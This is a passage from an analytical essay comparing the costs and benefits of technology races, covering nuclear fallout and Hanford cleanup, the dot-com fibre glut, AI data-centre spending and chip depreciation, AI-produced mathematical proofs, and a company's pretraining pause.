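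Estimates for the United States alone vary greatly with the method used. The cancer institute's scientists estimated people's radiation doses and multiplied them by the risk per dose seen in other exposed groups, such as survivors of the two bombings. They expect about 22,000 cancers from external exposure, half of them fatal. They also expect about 49,000 thyroid cancers from the Nevada tests (range 11,300 to 212,000), but fewer than one in ten thyroid cancers is fatal. Meyers (2017), in *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy*, instead compared fallout with death rates county by county. Quartz's *US nuclear tests killed far more civilians than we knew* (2017) gives his total as 340,000 to 690,000 deaths between 1951 and 1973.

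Meyers's method can detect deaths from causes other than cancer, but it can also count deaths from anything else that made dusty, downwind counties less healthy. His total is so much higher than the dose-based estimate that it needs strong confirmation. The dose-based method relies on the uncertain assumption that very small doses do proportionate harm. If fallout raised each person's chance of a fatal cancer by only one in 5,000, it would kill 600,000 out of three billion people, and doctors could not identify which deaths it had caused.

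Kharecha and Hansen's estimate of 1.84 million lives saved, like estimates of fallout deaths, comes from multiplying a small risk by a large population, so anyone who counts those lives as a benefit cannot dismiss fallout deaths as speculative.

Compensation is a poor guide to the size of the harm because it reflects each country's rules as well as the number of people that country injured. IPPNW (2026), an international doctors' group, reports that the main American scheme has paid nearly $2.9 billion, while France has awarded €90.8 million to 1,026 people.

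### Cleaning up Hanford and paying for the arsenal

Hanford made plutonium until the late 1980s and left about 55 million gallons of radioactive and hazardous waste in 177 underground tanks. GAO's *Hanford Cleanup*, a 2026 report by Congress's auditors, repeats the Department of Energy's current estimate that finishing the cleanup will cost between $364 billion and $589 billion, with active work until 2086. The department has already spent $65 billion, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE report says Hanford cleanup costs $72 billion above 2022 estimate*. Even the lower estimate for this one site is about ten times the cost of the whole wartime project.

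The estimate is still very uncertain. Tri-Cities Business News reports that in 2016 the department expected the remaining work to cost $107.7 billion. By 2022 its upper estimate was $640 billion. GAO thinks that setting more of the waste in a concrete-like grout instead of glass could save up to $210 billion. Most of the waste comes from Cold War production, so the wartime project accounts for only part of the cost. But the first tanks date from the war, when engineers put the waste underground and left its final disposal for later.

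The weapons themselves cost much more. *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 Brookings Institution study edited by Stephen Schwartz, put American spending on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996 at about $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars. Most of it went on the aircraft, missiles and submarines that carry the bombs. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office projected another $946 billion for the ten years to 2034. The extra cost of the arsenal is smaller than the total because some of this money replaced other military spending. President Eisenhower, for example, relied on nuclear weapons partly because he thought they were cheaper than a large army.

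### Deterrence and two false alarms

The arsenal's defenders say it has kept the peace. The great powers fought two enormous wars in the thirty years before 1945 and have not fought each other directly on that scale since, despite crises over Berlin and Cuba. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this the "long peace" and attributes it partly to nuclear weapons. Leaders who know that a war could destroy their own capital have an obvious reason to avoid it.

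The political scientist John Mueller thinks the memory of the Second World War would have been enough to restrain the superpowers even without nuclear weapons, since both were fairly content with what they held. Nuclear weapons also did not prevent wars in Korea and Vietnam that killed millions. Large wars are so irregular that a long gap between them proves little. Aaron Clauset, who studied wars fought since 1823, calculated in 2018 that the postwar peace would have to last at least another century before it stood out statistically from earlier patterns.

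The arsenals also created a new danger that a false alarm could start a nuclear war. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack, and fighter aircraft took off. Officers checked their satellites and radars, which showed no attack, and then discovered that data from a training exercise had got into the live system. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would be much bigger. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. Neither incident led to war, but that is weak evidence of safety because nobody would be counting near-misses after a nuclear war.

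Deterrence probably did some good, but its value depends on how likely it was to prevent a conventional world war and how likely it was to cause a nuclear war, and neither probability is known. If a nuclear war would kill ten times as many people as a conventional world war, deterrence must prevent more than ten conventional world wars for each nuclear war it causes. Deterrence also does not obviously require a race. The United States had more than 31,000 warheads in 1967, but a few hundred that could survive an attack would have been enough to destroy the Soviet Union's largest cities. Deterrence is also the purpose of the weapons, so it supports the security argument for racing more than the spillover argument.

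### Where to stop counting

The verdict on the bomb project depends on how much of this history the account includes.

| What the account covers | Benefits | Harms and costs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project to 1945 | Possibly a shorter war; almost no civilian benefits yet | 110,000 to 210,000 deaths; about $2 billion | Depends on the dispute over Japan's surrender; spillovers hardly matter |
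| Civil nuclear technology | Some years of earlier electricity and isotopes | Power-station accidents and waste; perhaps a worse reactor | Probably favourable |
| The whole arms race | All of the above, later computing and laboratory research, and perhaps deterrence | All of the above, fallout, Hanford, the arsenal and the risk of nuclear war | Depends mainly on deterrence and the risk of war |

The middle row is a fair account of nuclear power but not of the race, because it leaves out the weapons, which were the race's purpose. The bottom row is the most complete. It includes an estimated 470,000 lives saved by nuclear power arriving earlier and 430,000 cancer deaths from fallout by 2000. Both figures are too rough to establish which is larger, but they are close enough that Hobart cannot rely on nuclear power alone to show that the bomb did more good than harm.

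A defender can object that somebody would have built the bomb eventually, so much of the harm would have happened anyway. This is fair if the defender makes the same allowance for reactors, but it reduces some harms more than others. A given series of tests would spread much the same fallout in the 1960s as in the 1950s, so a later bomb might only have postponed those deaths. But the danger of war accumulates with every year that two large arsenals face each other, and bringing the bomb forward by ten years may have added ten such years. Nobody knows whether a later bomb would have arrived in a calmer world where governments could have agreed to control it.

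An assessment of a race should count benefits and harms up to the same date. The common mistake is to follow the benefits for decades but stop counting the harms when somebody wins, for example by crediting the Manhattan Project with the electricity of the 1970s while counting only the money spent by 1945 against it. The Shippingport nuclear plant began supplying electricity to the Pittsburgh area in December 1957. By then both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs, fallout had reached Rongelap, and Hanford was still adding radioactive waste to its tanks.

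## Ask what an investment race leaves behind: dot-com fibre and AI data centres

Governments paid for radar, the atomic bomb and the Apollo programme, but investors are paying for most AI development, so Bezos and Thompson compare it with the private race to lay fibre-optic cable during the late-1990s internet boom. The comparison supports tolerating a race in AI only if the leftover cable did a lot of good and AI companies are also building things that will last.

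### How carriers came to lay too much cable

Fibre-optic cables carry calls and data as pulses of light through strands of glass. In 1996 Congress opened American telecommunications to more competition, and new carriers such as Level 3 and Global Crossing set out to challenge the established companies. According to *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*, an MSNBC story reposted by Neowin, more than a dozen companies built expensive networks because they believed internet traffic was doubling every three months.

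Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, compared this belief, which had once been roughly true, with measurements. In his 2002 talk *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, he estimated that traffic on American backbones (the internet's long-distance trunk lines) grew from about 16 terabytes in December 1994 to 1,500 in December 1996, or nearly tenfold a year. After that, traffic only doubled each year, but people in the industry kept repeating the old rate.

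In April 1998, a US Commerce Department paper gave official backing to the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which it attributed to UUNet, WorldCom's internet business. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the department's source to a white paper by the software company Inktomi, which credited UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. Three days later, Odlyzko (2010) added that O'Dell and a colleague had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNet's own network rather than traffic. A company building fast can double its capacity every 100 days whether or not anyone uses it.

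Over four years, traffic that doubles every year grows 16-fold, while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 25,000-fold.

Carriers also assumed that the whole long-distance network would grow as fast as the internet. At the end of 1997, the internet used only 10 per cent of the network's bandwidth. Telephone calls used 45 per cent and were growing by 10 per cent a year, while private business lines used the other 45 per cent and were growing by 40 per cent. If demand in 1997 was 100, then four years at those rates gives

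(45 × 1.1⁴) + (45 × 1.4⁴) + (10 × 2⁴) ≈ 66 + 173 + 160 = 399

Demand should therefore have grown about fourfold by the end of 2001, and Odlyzko reports that it did. Over the same period, carriers increased the length of fibre in their networks fivefold and new optical equipment let each strand carry 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold.

Cheap credit paid for this. Jack Grubman, a leading Wall Street telecoms analyst, called companies with a lot of bandwidth "good values at any price". Equipment makers lent customers the money to buy their products, and by 2000 Lucent alone had committed about $8 billion to such loans.

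Laying extra cable also made sense for each carrier. Digging a trench and getting permission for it usually cost far more than the fibre, so a carrier with an open trench would add strands it might never need. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, another mailing-list discussion, Odlyzko recalls that carriers often laid four conduits (empty pipes for cable) and pulled fibre through only one. The waste came from a dozen companies doing this at once. If twelve carriers each build for a quarter of the expected traffic, they build three times the capacity needed even when the forecast is right.

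Global Crossing's history helps to separate the effects of the race from those of the bad forecast. While consulting on lawsuits after the crash, Odlyzko learned that the company had planned its first transatlantic cable on two assumptions. It correctly assumed that demand would double each year, but it also assumed that competitors would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. The second assumption was wrong, and the myth of much faster growth attracted many competitors. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, owing $12.4 billion.

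### What the crash cost, and who bought the cables

By 2002 only 2.7 per cent of the fibre was in use, according to an article cited in the mailing-list discussion. This figure exaggerates the waste, because the unused strands were the cheapest part of the network, and a carrier that lit only two of 96 strands was still using its trench.

Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told the Senate in July 2002 that the industry had lost about 500,000 jobs and $2 trillion in market value. Much of the $2 trillion was paper wealth. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), a blog post about the "100 days" claim, puts the cost of the mistake at $200 billion. That is only a blogger's headline figure, but a figure of roughly that size is a more plausible estimate of the cost of the labour and materials used to build unneeded networks.

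The losses also fell on people who had not chosen to take the risk. New York State's pension fund for public employees lost more than $300 million on WorldCom, and many WorldCom workers had their retirement savings in the company's shares. Suppliers suffered too. Lucent went from about 153,000 employees in 1999 to around 35,000 in 2003, partly because it spun off some divisions. Shares in Corning, the leading maker of fibre, fell from over $100 in 2000 to under $2 in 2002.

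Buyers then bought the networks for a fraction of their cost. Singapore's ST Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5 per cent of Global Crossing, and India's Tata group paid $130 million for an undersea network that had cost Tyco roughly $3 billion. Google began buying unused fibre in 2005. One engineer in the mailing-list discussion says that a federal programme in 2009 absorbed most of the early public fibre into networks for schools, police and fire stations.

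### How much the internet owed to the surplus

The price of bandwidth did fall. William Norton, who collected prices from network operators for years, put the monthly price of a one-megabit-per-second connection to the rest of the internet at $1,200 in 1998, $200 in 2002 and $5 in 2010. By 2015 it was 63 cents.

But the price fell by roughly 35 per cent a year before 2002, from 2002 to 2010, and after 2010. If leftover fibre had been the main cause, the price should have dropped sharply after the crash and levelled off as the surplus ran out. The steady fall suggests that better optical equipment was the main cause. Even if carriers had laid no new fibre between 1997 and 2001, equipment that carried 100 times as much per strand could have met a fourfold increase in demand many times over.

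Defenders of the boom can answer that carriers' orders paid for much of that equipment's development, as Apollo's orders did for microchips. They can add that older fibre did not always work with the new equipment, and that the established companies might have kept prices high without new competitors. These are good points, and they suggest that the race's most useful products were better equipment and more competition, rather than the surplus cable Bezos praised.

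Odlyzko's impression is that much of the fibre from around 2000 was never used because better fibre came on the market, though he would like better data on this. Carriers sometimes ran the new fibre through empty conduits beside the old, so if he is right, the conduits were the most durable part of the investment. Another engineer, however, thinks that most long-distance fibre from the period should still be usable.

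Most users also depended more on the last mile, the connection between a home or office and the network, than on the backbone. Odlyzko, then at AT&T's laboratories, predicted in *Internet growth myths* that the fibre glut would make the last mile more important. In 2002 most online American homes still used dial-up. He estimated that carrying all American backbone traffic cost about $2 billion a year, while businesses and institutions were paying about $15 billion a year for their connections. A home broadband user accounted for about $3 a month of backbone costs, so doubling the backbone price would have deterred few people from getting broadband. Cable and telephone companies had to spend tens of billions of dollars on local networks before most people could use the cheap capacity.

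These sums allow a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose backbone capacity would have cost twice as much for five years without the surplus. Users would have paid about $2 billion more a year, or $10 billion in total, which is far less than $200 billion. Part of that $10 billion would also be a transfer, because a customer who gets cheap bandwidth from a bankrupt carrier gains what its lenders lose.

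The estimate leaves out new uses of the internet that low prices encouraged, which could be worth much more. In the same 2002 talk, Odlyzko expected people to download files instead of streaming video, and thought internet costs were not yet low enough to threaten the video-rental chain Blockbuster. YouTube started in 2005, Netflix began streaming in 2007, and Blockbuster went bankrupt in 2010. Cheap undersea cables also helped Indian companies sell software and telephone services to American customers. If plentiful capacity let such businesses start even a year or two earlier, the boom looks considerably better.

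Steadier building would probably still have produced most of this. Carriers that planned for traffic to double each year, as Global Crossing did, would have added fibre as they needed it and installed new equipment on existing strands. Prices might have fallen more slowly for a few years, and some undersea routes might have opened later. The surplus could not have lasted long anyway. Capacity had grown 500-fold and demand fourfold, so carriers had about 125 times as much capacity relative to demand as in 1997. Demand that doubled every year would have filled it in seven years.

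### The scale of the AI build-out

AI companies are spending far more than the telecoms companies did. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune that five companies planned up to $828 billion of capital spending in 2026, mainly on data centres, chips and other equipment for AI. Amazon planned $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which includes the AI company xAI, up to $88 billion.

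Commitments for later years are larger still. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026), a Next Web article based on Bloomberg's count, reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed $1.3 trillion to future leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion to other orders. Some of these commitments are unrelated to data centres. Adding them to the $828 billion would be misleading, because the two counts cover different companies and may overlap.

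These companies are much richer than the carriers of the 1990s, but four of the five in Fortune's count spent more on investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses brought in. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Fortune that their borrowing could raise the cost of capital for other businesses and that a downturn among them could spread to the wider economy. Outsiders might then share the losses, as they did in the telecoms crash.

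The equipment could be useful even if the investment disappoints financially. Gartner (2026), a research firm, calculated that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover announced spending, financing costs and a 12 per cent return. Hong (2026) reported in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* that Gartner expects them to get no more than $3.6 trillion. But some of the buildings will be in use long after 2030, and a data centre does the same work for its customers whether its owner earns a return of 4 per cent or 12 per cent.

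### What would be left, part by part

AI companies spend money on things that wear out or become outdated at very different speeds. The useful lives given below are typical figures for buildings and power connections, but rough judgements for staff and models.

| Part | Useful life | Reuse after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Seven to nine years before large operators retire them; some investors assume three | Companies can rent them by the hour; moving or selling them is harder |
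| Buildings | 20 to 40 years, with less for cooling and backup power | A new owner can install newer chips or ordinary servers |
| Power connections | 30 years or more | Another data centre can take over the supply, and so can a factory if the site suits it |
| Trained staff | A whole career, although particular skills date quickly | Other employers can hire them |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | One or two years near the frontier; indefinite as a file | Anyone can copy them cheaply if the owner releases them; otherwise they may stay locked away |

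Power connections are the closest match to the empty conduits of the 1990s. They take years to obtain, do not become obsolete, and allow the next owner to attach better equipment. But a large power supply in a remote place may have no other use.

Buildings also last, but if demand for computing fell, they would be little more useful than ordinary warehouses, which cost less to build. Trained staff can take their skills to other companies at any time, with or without a crash. Model weights produce the largest spillovers when companies publish them, but a company racing to keep its lead has a reason to keep them private.

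Chips are harder to pass on than the table might suggest. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that owners rarely move a rack of chips once they have installed it, so a new customer usually rents hours on it where it stands. The loan agreements of several AI computing companies, including CoreWeave, do not allow ordinary sales of the servers. Linda Li of the recycling company Re-Teck argues that owners need to plan for reuse before they install the hardware (reported in Vincent, 2026, *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*). A company in a hurry is unlikely to make that a priority.

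### How long an AI chip stays valuable

Investors disagree most about the chips, and the dispute began over accounting. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) explains that a company spreads a chip's cost over its expected life, so a $40,000 chip costs $10,000 a year if the company assumes four years and $5,000 if it assumes eight. Michael Burry, who famously bet against the American housing market before 2008, thinks the big technology companies assume lives that are too long. He estimates that they will understate this expense by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replies that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

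The chips themselves hold up well. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites a computing centre that ran 448 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 895 days and 608 of its newer H100s for 146 days. The centre replaced six chips in total, less than 1 per cent a year for either type. Google kept one older chip model in service until nine years after its launch. The widely quoted claim that heavy use destroys chips within one to three years comes from a single post that quoted an unnamed engineer.

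The rent for an H100 fell from more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 to $3.60 by early 2025. One-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025. Zeoli calculates that a company that bought an H100 for $40,000 in late 2023 would collect about $101,000 over six years after running costs, half of it in the first two years.

Burry's critics have a good reply in the A100, which Amazon first rented out in 2020 at $4.10 an hour. Six years later it still brings in between $1.02 and $1.58 an hour, while electricity and space cost about 40 cents an hour. In August 2026 CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs to 2029. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) suggests that demand might last because open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can do useful work on older chips. The cheapest suitable open-weight model completed a task for about a fifth of the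 cost of a comparable closed model.

But lenders and investors are more cautious. Zeoli notes that lenders want loans secured on chips to be repaid within three to five years. Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) found that banks and investors valued the chips lower than Nvidia does. Rajgopal adds that an old chip still working does not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment paid off.

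The evidence mostly favours a useful life of six years or more for AI chips, at least while demand is strong. By March 2026 the price of one-year H100 contracts had recovered to $2.35, and customers had taken all the on-demand capacity. Nobody has yet seen what happens to old chips in a crash. CoreWeave got 67 per cent of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft, so a few large customers could cut back and quickly bring rents down.

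The next user benefits from the low rent that hurts a chip's owner. Society loses the chip only when it is no longer worth the electricity and space it takes up. If power is scarce, that could happen well before the chip fails, because a newer chip could do more work with the same electricity.

### What remains of $100 billion after five years

Suppose a company spends $40 billion on buildings and power connections that last 25 years, and $60 billion on chips. If each loses value evenly over its life, then

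value left = 40 × (1 − 5/25) + 60 × (1 − 5/chip life)

with the second term at zero if the chips last less than five years. The buildings and power connections are worth $32 billion after five years. If chips last three years, that is all that remains. If they last eight years, the chips are worth another $22.5 billion and the total is $54.5 billion.

The A100's history supports something close to the second case. Its rent has fallen by about 18 per cent a year. At that rate, a chip's rent after five years would be 37 per cent of what it was at the start, and $60 billion of chips would be worth about $22 billion. This estimate is slightly too high, because running costs do not fall with the rent.

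The same $100 billion spent on trenches and conduits with a 25-year life would still be worth $80 billion. An AI boom therefore leaves behind less per dollar than the fibre boom did, under either assumption about how long chips last. Shifting $10 billion from chips to buildings would add $8 billion to the remaining value if chips last three years, but only $4.25 billion if they last eight.

The race is not responsible for everything that remains, because a slower build-out would also have left buildings and power connections. A company that buys chips in 2029 also gets much better ones for its money than a company that bought in 2026, while a fibre trench is much the same in either year. Most of what a race adds is therefore the work that the extra chips do in their first few years, when AI use is also most expensive. Little of that value is left for whoever buys the equipment after a crash.

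### Cheap computing for anyone

Low prices after a crash would also help people who want to do harm. An owner whose chips would otherwise sit idle has little reason to ask what a paying customer is doing with them. Renting a thousand A100s for a month costs about $730,000 at $1.02 an hour each, compared with almost $3 million at the 2020 price. If rents fell to the running cost of 40 cents an hour, it would cost about $290,000.

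A company that sells access to its own model can refuse requests or ban users, but it can't do this to someone who runs an open-weight model on rented chips. Ornn calculates that running a model this way can cost as little as 12 cents per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text) if the chips are always busy. Attackers could use such a model to write malicious software or run many attacks at once. When chips are cheap to rent, safety tests also become a larger share of the cost of training or modifying a model, so careless developers could skip them.

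Surplus fibre had some of the same effect, because cheap bandwidth also helped spammers and people who shared pirated films. But unlike a cable, which only carries what somebody has already made, a data centre can be used to produce the attack itself. Universities, hospitals and security researchers would benefit from cheap chips too, and would probably be most of the customers, but they could still lose out overall if a few other customers did enough damage.

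## Separate the benefits of AI from the benefits of the AI race

Cheap second-hand chips would be a by-product of AI development, as radar landings were of the Second World War and cheaper microchips were of the Moon programme. Most of the benefits people expect from AI, however, are what AI companies are trying to produce. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, names benefits in medicine, science, poverty reduction and the quality of human life. He writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he expected AI to become the best way to speed up medical research.

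A by-product may never appear if nobody pays for the main project. Radio astronomers, for example, could hardly have bought the radar sets that the army gave away. But investors will usually fund a product that millions of people want, even without a rival. If AI leads to a cure for a disease, somebody would probably have built AI capable of finding it eventually, so a defender of the race can credit it only with the years by which the cure came sooner.

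The benefit is also harder to separate from the danger, because the same general-purpose model that helps a biologist design a drug might help somebody else design a weapon.

### The value of an earlier date

The calculation used for radar also works for results that AI has yet to produce. For each one,

benefit of racing = v × t

where v is again the result's yearly value and t is the number of years by which racing advances it. The total is the sum over all results, less the value of any delays.

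The time gained depends on how far away the result is. If racing makes research r times as fast, a result that would take D years at the slower pace takes D ÷ r years, so

t = D × (1 − 1/r)

If racing doubles the pace of progress, a result that was one year away arrives six months sooner, and a result that was ten years away arrives five years sooner. If the second is a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, racing saves 500,000 people who would otherwise have died. This is a serious argument for speed, but it depends most on distant results, whose dates and value are the hardest to estimate.

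Some steps also take just as long no matter how fast the AI improves. If clinical trials take three of the ten years, racing halves only the other seven. The treatment arrives three and a half years sooner, and the number of lives saved falls to 350,000.

### Two proofs on the same day

Advances in mathematics have unusually clear dates. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, explains the result. The determinant and the permanent are both calculated from a square table of numbers, and their formulas differ only in that the determinant has some minus signs. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant, but the new proofs show that there is no comparably fast way to calculate the permanent by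 adding and multiplying.

OpenAI and Anthropic released their proofs 3 hours and 47 minutes apart, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report. Even if the theorem were worth $1 billion a year, having it that much sooner would be worth only about $430,000. Without Anthropic, mathematicians would also have a slightly weaker theorem. Anthropic's proof shows that a calculation for an n-by-n table needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as exp((log n)^(4/3)), while OpenAI's proof has an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3.

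OpenAI may have hurried its release after seeing Anthropic's, so the companies could have finished more than four hours apart. But OpenAI had probably done most of the work by then, since its paper came with about 440,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

The two companies had already tied once that autumn, on 26 October, when both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's method is faster than trying every possibility only when a problem has more than 10^10,000 variables. No real problem is nearly that large, so for practical purposes v is currently close to zero.

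These ties show that removing one company would have delayed the proofs very little. They are weaker evidence about removing the race, because both companies might have moved more slowly if neither had a rival. The companies earn almost nothing directly from theorems, and they probably use computing time on such problems partly to look more capable than a competitor. So rivalry may have brought both proofs forward by months or years, even though neither company alone brought them forward by more than a few hours.

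### The Riemann hypothesis

No other AI company is known to have been about to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November after months of work with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes it as about 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper. On 21 November, the Lean community certified that the code proves the hypothesis.

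Within hours, Ravi Vakil (2026) posted a competing draft proof in *Hurried Announcement*, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Vakil had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing before announcing the proof. If the draft were correct, AI would have brought the result forward by roughly a year. But Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil warned that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. It is therefore weak evidence that a human proof was close.

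It is very hard to say when the proof would otherwise have arrived. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recalls that someone asked him at a dinner the evening before the announcement whether AI would need several more years. He advised against being sure. Since OpenAI and Anthropic were level on other problems, a second company might have found a proof within months, but it could also have taken several years.

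The full proof would add less value than its fame suggests. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered an AI proof of a weaker version, which human experts had already worked through. Aaronson thinks the weaker version had most of the full version's consequences for number theory. An estimate of v should therefore include only what the full proof adds.

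Mathematicians also want to understand why the hypothesis is true, which Aaronson expects to take them years. If their progress is limited by their own time rather than by a lack of proofs, getting this proof six months sooner could advance their understanding by much less than six months.

### Hurricane forecasts

Better hurricane forecasts help people who have never heard of the company that made them. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that the model had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30 per cent at five days.

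An extra day of warning gives a city more time to decide whom to evacuate. Suppose it is worth $400 million a year in lives and property saved and unnecessary evacuations avoided. The race's benefit is then $200 million if rivalry brought the model forward by six months, or $800 million if it did so by two years.

The shorter period seems more likely. Google competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to build the best general-purpose models, but hurricane forecasting is a separate and much smaller project. Public weather agencies were working on the same idea, and the government-funded European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI forecasting system in February 2025. Such systems learn from decades of weather records that public bodies collected.

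A defender can fairly reply that the larger race paid for better chips and trained many of the researchers. But this makes the hurricane model only partly a by-product of the race, and the defender would still have to show how many years earlier the model arrived because of it.

Rivalry probably contributed more to the theorems than to the forecasts, but the forecasts are much more useful to the public. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show why anyone who wants to credit the race with AI's benefits has to estimate v and t for the same result, instead of taking a high value from one result and a long delay from another.

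### Lower prices and open models

Racing may do more good by making AI cheap than by producing any particular discovery. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall that was much faster than the average.

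If prices fall at the average rate, a hospital that could not afford a $130,000 project this year could do it next year for $10,000. Competition helps lower prices because a company that cuts its costs but keeps its prices high will lose customers to a cheaper rival.

Open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, add to this pressure because any company with suitable chips can sell access to them. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A leading company therefore has only a short time to charge a high price for something nobody else offers.

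The fall in prices is the best evidence that competition spreads AI's benefits, but competition does not explain all of it. A company with no competitors would still want to use less electricity and fewer chips, though it would have less reason to pass the savings on to customers. Epoch AI's figure combines these effects, and nobody has measured how much more slowly prices would fall without a race.

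Falling prices can also lead people to count the same benefit twice. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a three-month delay to all AI progress would mean that on any given day users paid about 1.9 times as much for the same ability, because 13 to the power of one quarter is about 1.9. That higher price reflects the same three-month delay, so anyone who has already counted three months of lost benefits should not add it as a separate loss.

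### Duplicated work and withheld results

Competing AI developers often spend money duplicating each other's work. After OpenAI's model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, Alpöge tried the problem on Anthropic's Mythos model. Mowshowitz's *AI #170* reports that Mythos could solve it too, sometimes with the same argument and sometimes with a different one.

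Duplication can be useful, since a second proof can confirm the first or introduce a useful new method. Academics also duplicate each other's work, not just companies. Scientific American reports that a graduate student and a pair of professors submitted separate proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography on the same day. All three credited the same OpenAI model with the core ideas. The expensive duplication is in training, where several companies build large general-purpose models with nearly the same abilities.

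Racing can also give a company something sooner without giving it to the public sooner. The journalist 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP with an internal research version of Claude. The public got the theorem but not the model. In the formula, t should run to the date when people can use a result, which may be much later for an unreleased model.

With released models, by contrast, outsiders can choose the problem and publish the answer. On the same day as the two VP ≠ VNP proofs, three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect every point in a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released that month. The practical gain is small because the previous methods were already almost as fast.

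Some results stay private for good reasons. In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) wrote on 27 November that he had specific information that AI companies would soon release a major advance in the theory of codebreaking that would not endanger any system in use. He had also heard rumours of results that would endanger such systems. If the rumours are true, publishing those results immediately could expose bank accounts and medical records before anyone had replaced the vulnerable codes. But other researchers can't build on a withheld result, as happened with the secret patents of the Second World War.

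### What one company's pause changes

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model pursues the aims its developers intend.

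Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, modelled the delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6 per cent of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The two figures could plausibly differ by a lot. Other companies kept training their models, and Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, so Anthropic may make up some of the time later. The delay could still be worthwhile if it makes Anthropic's next model safer or harder to steal. It could also encourage other companies to do the same, which a forecast of the direct effect might not capture.

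The same reasoning weakens a company's claim that it must race for the public's sake. If dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon without one company's full effort, useful ones probably do too, except those that no rival is working on. A six-week pause by one leading company might delay a new medical use of AI by only days if its rivals were doing similar work.

### A slower pace for everyone

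A slowdown that applied to all the leading companies would have much larger effects, both good and bad. If every company waited six weeks, benefits that depended on the next models could arrive up to six weeks later. If those benefits were worth $500 billion a year, the delay would cost the public as much as $58 billion.

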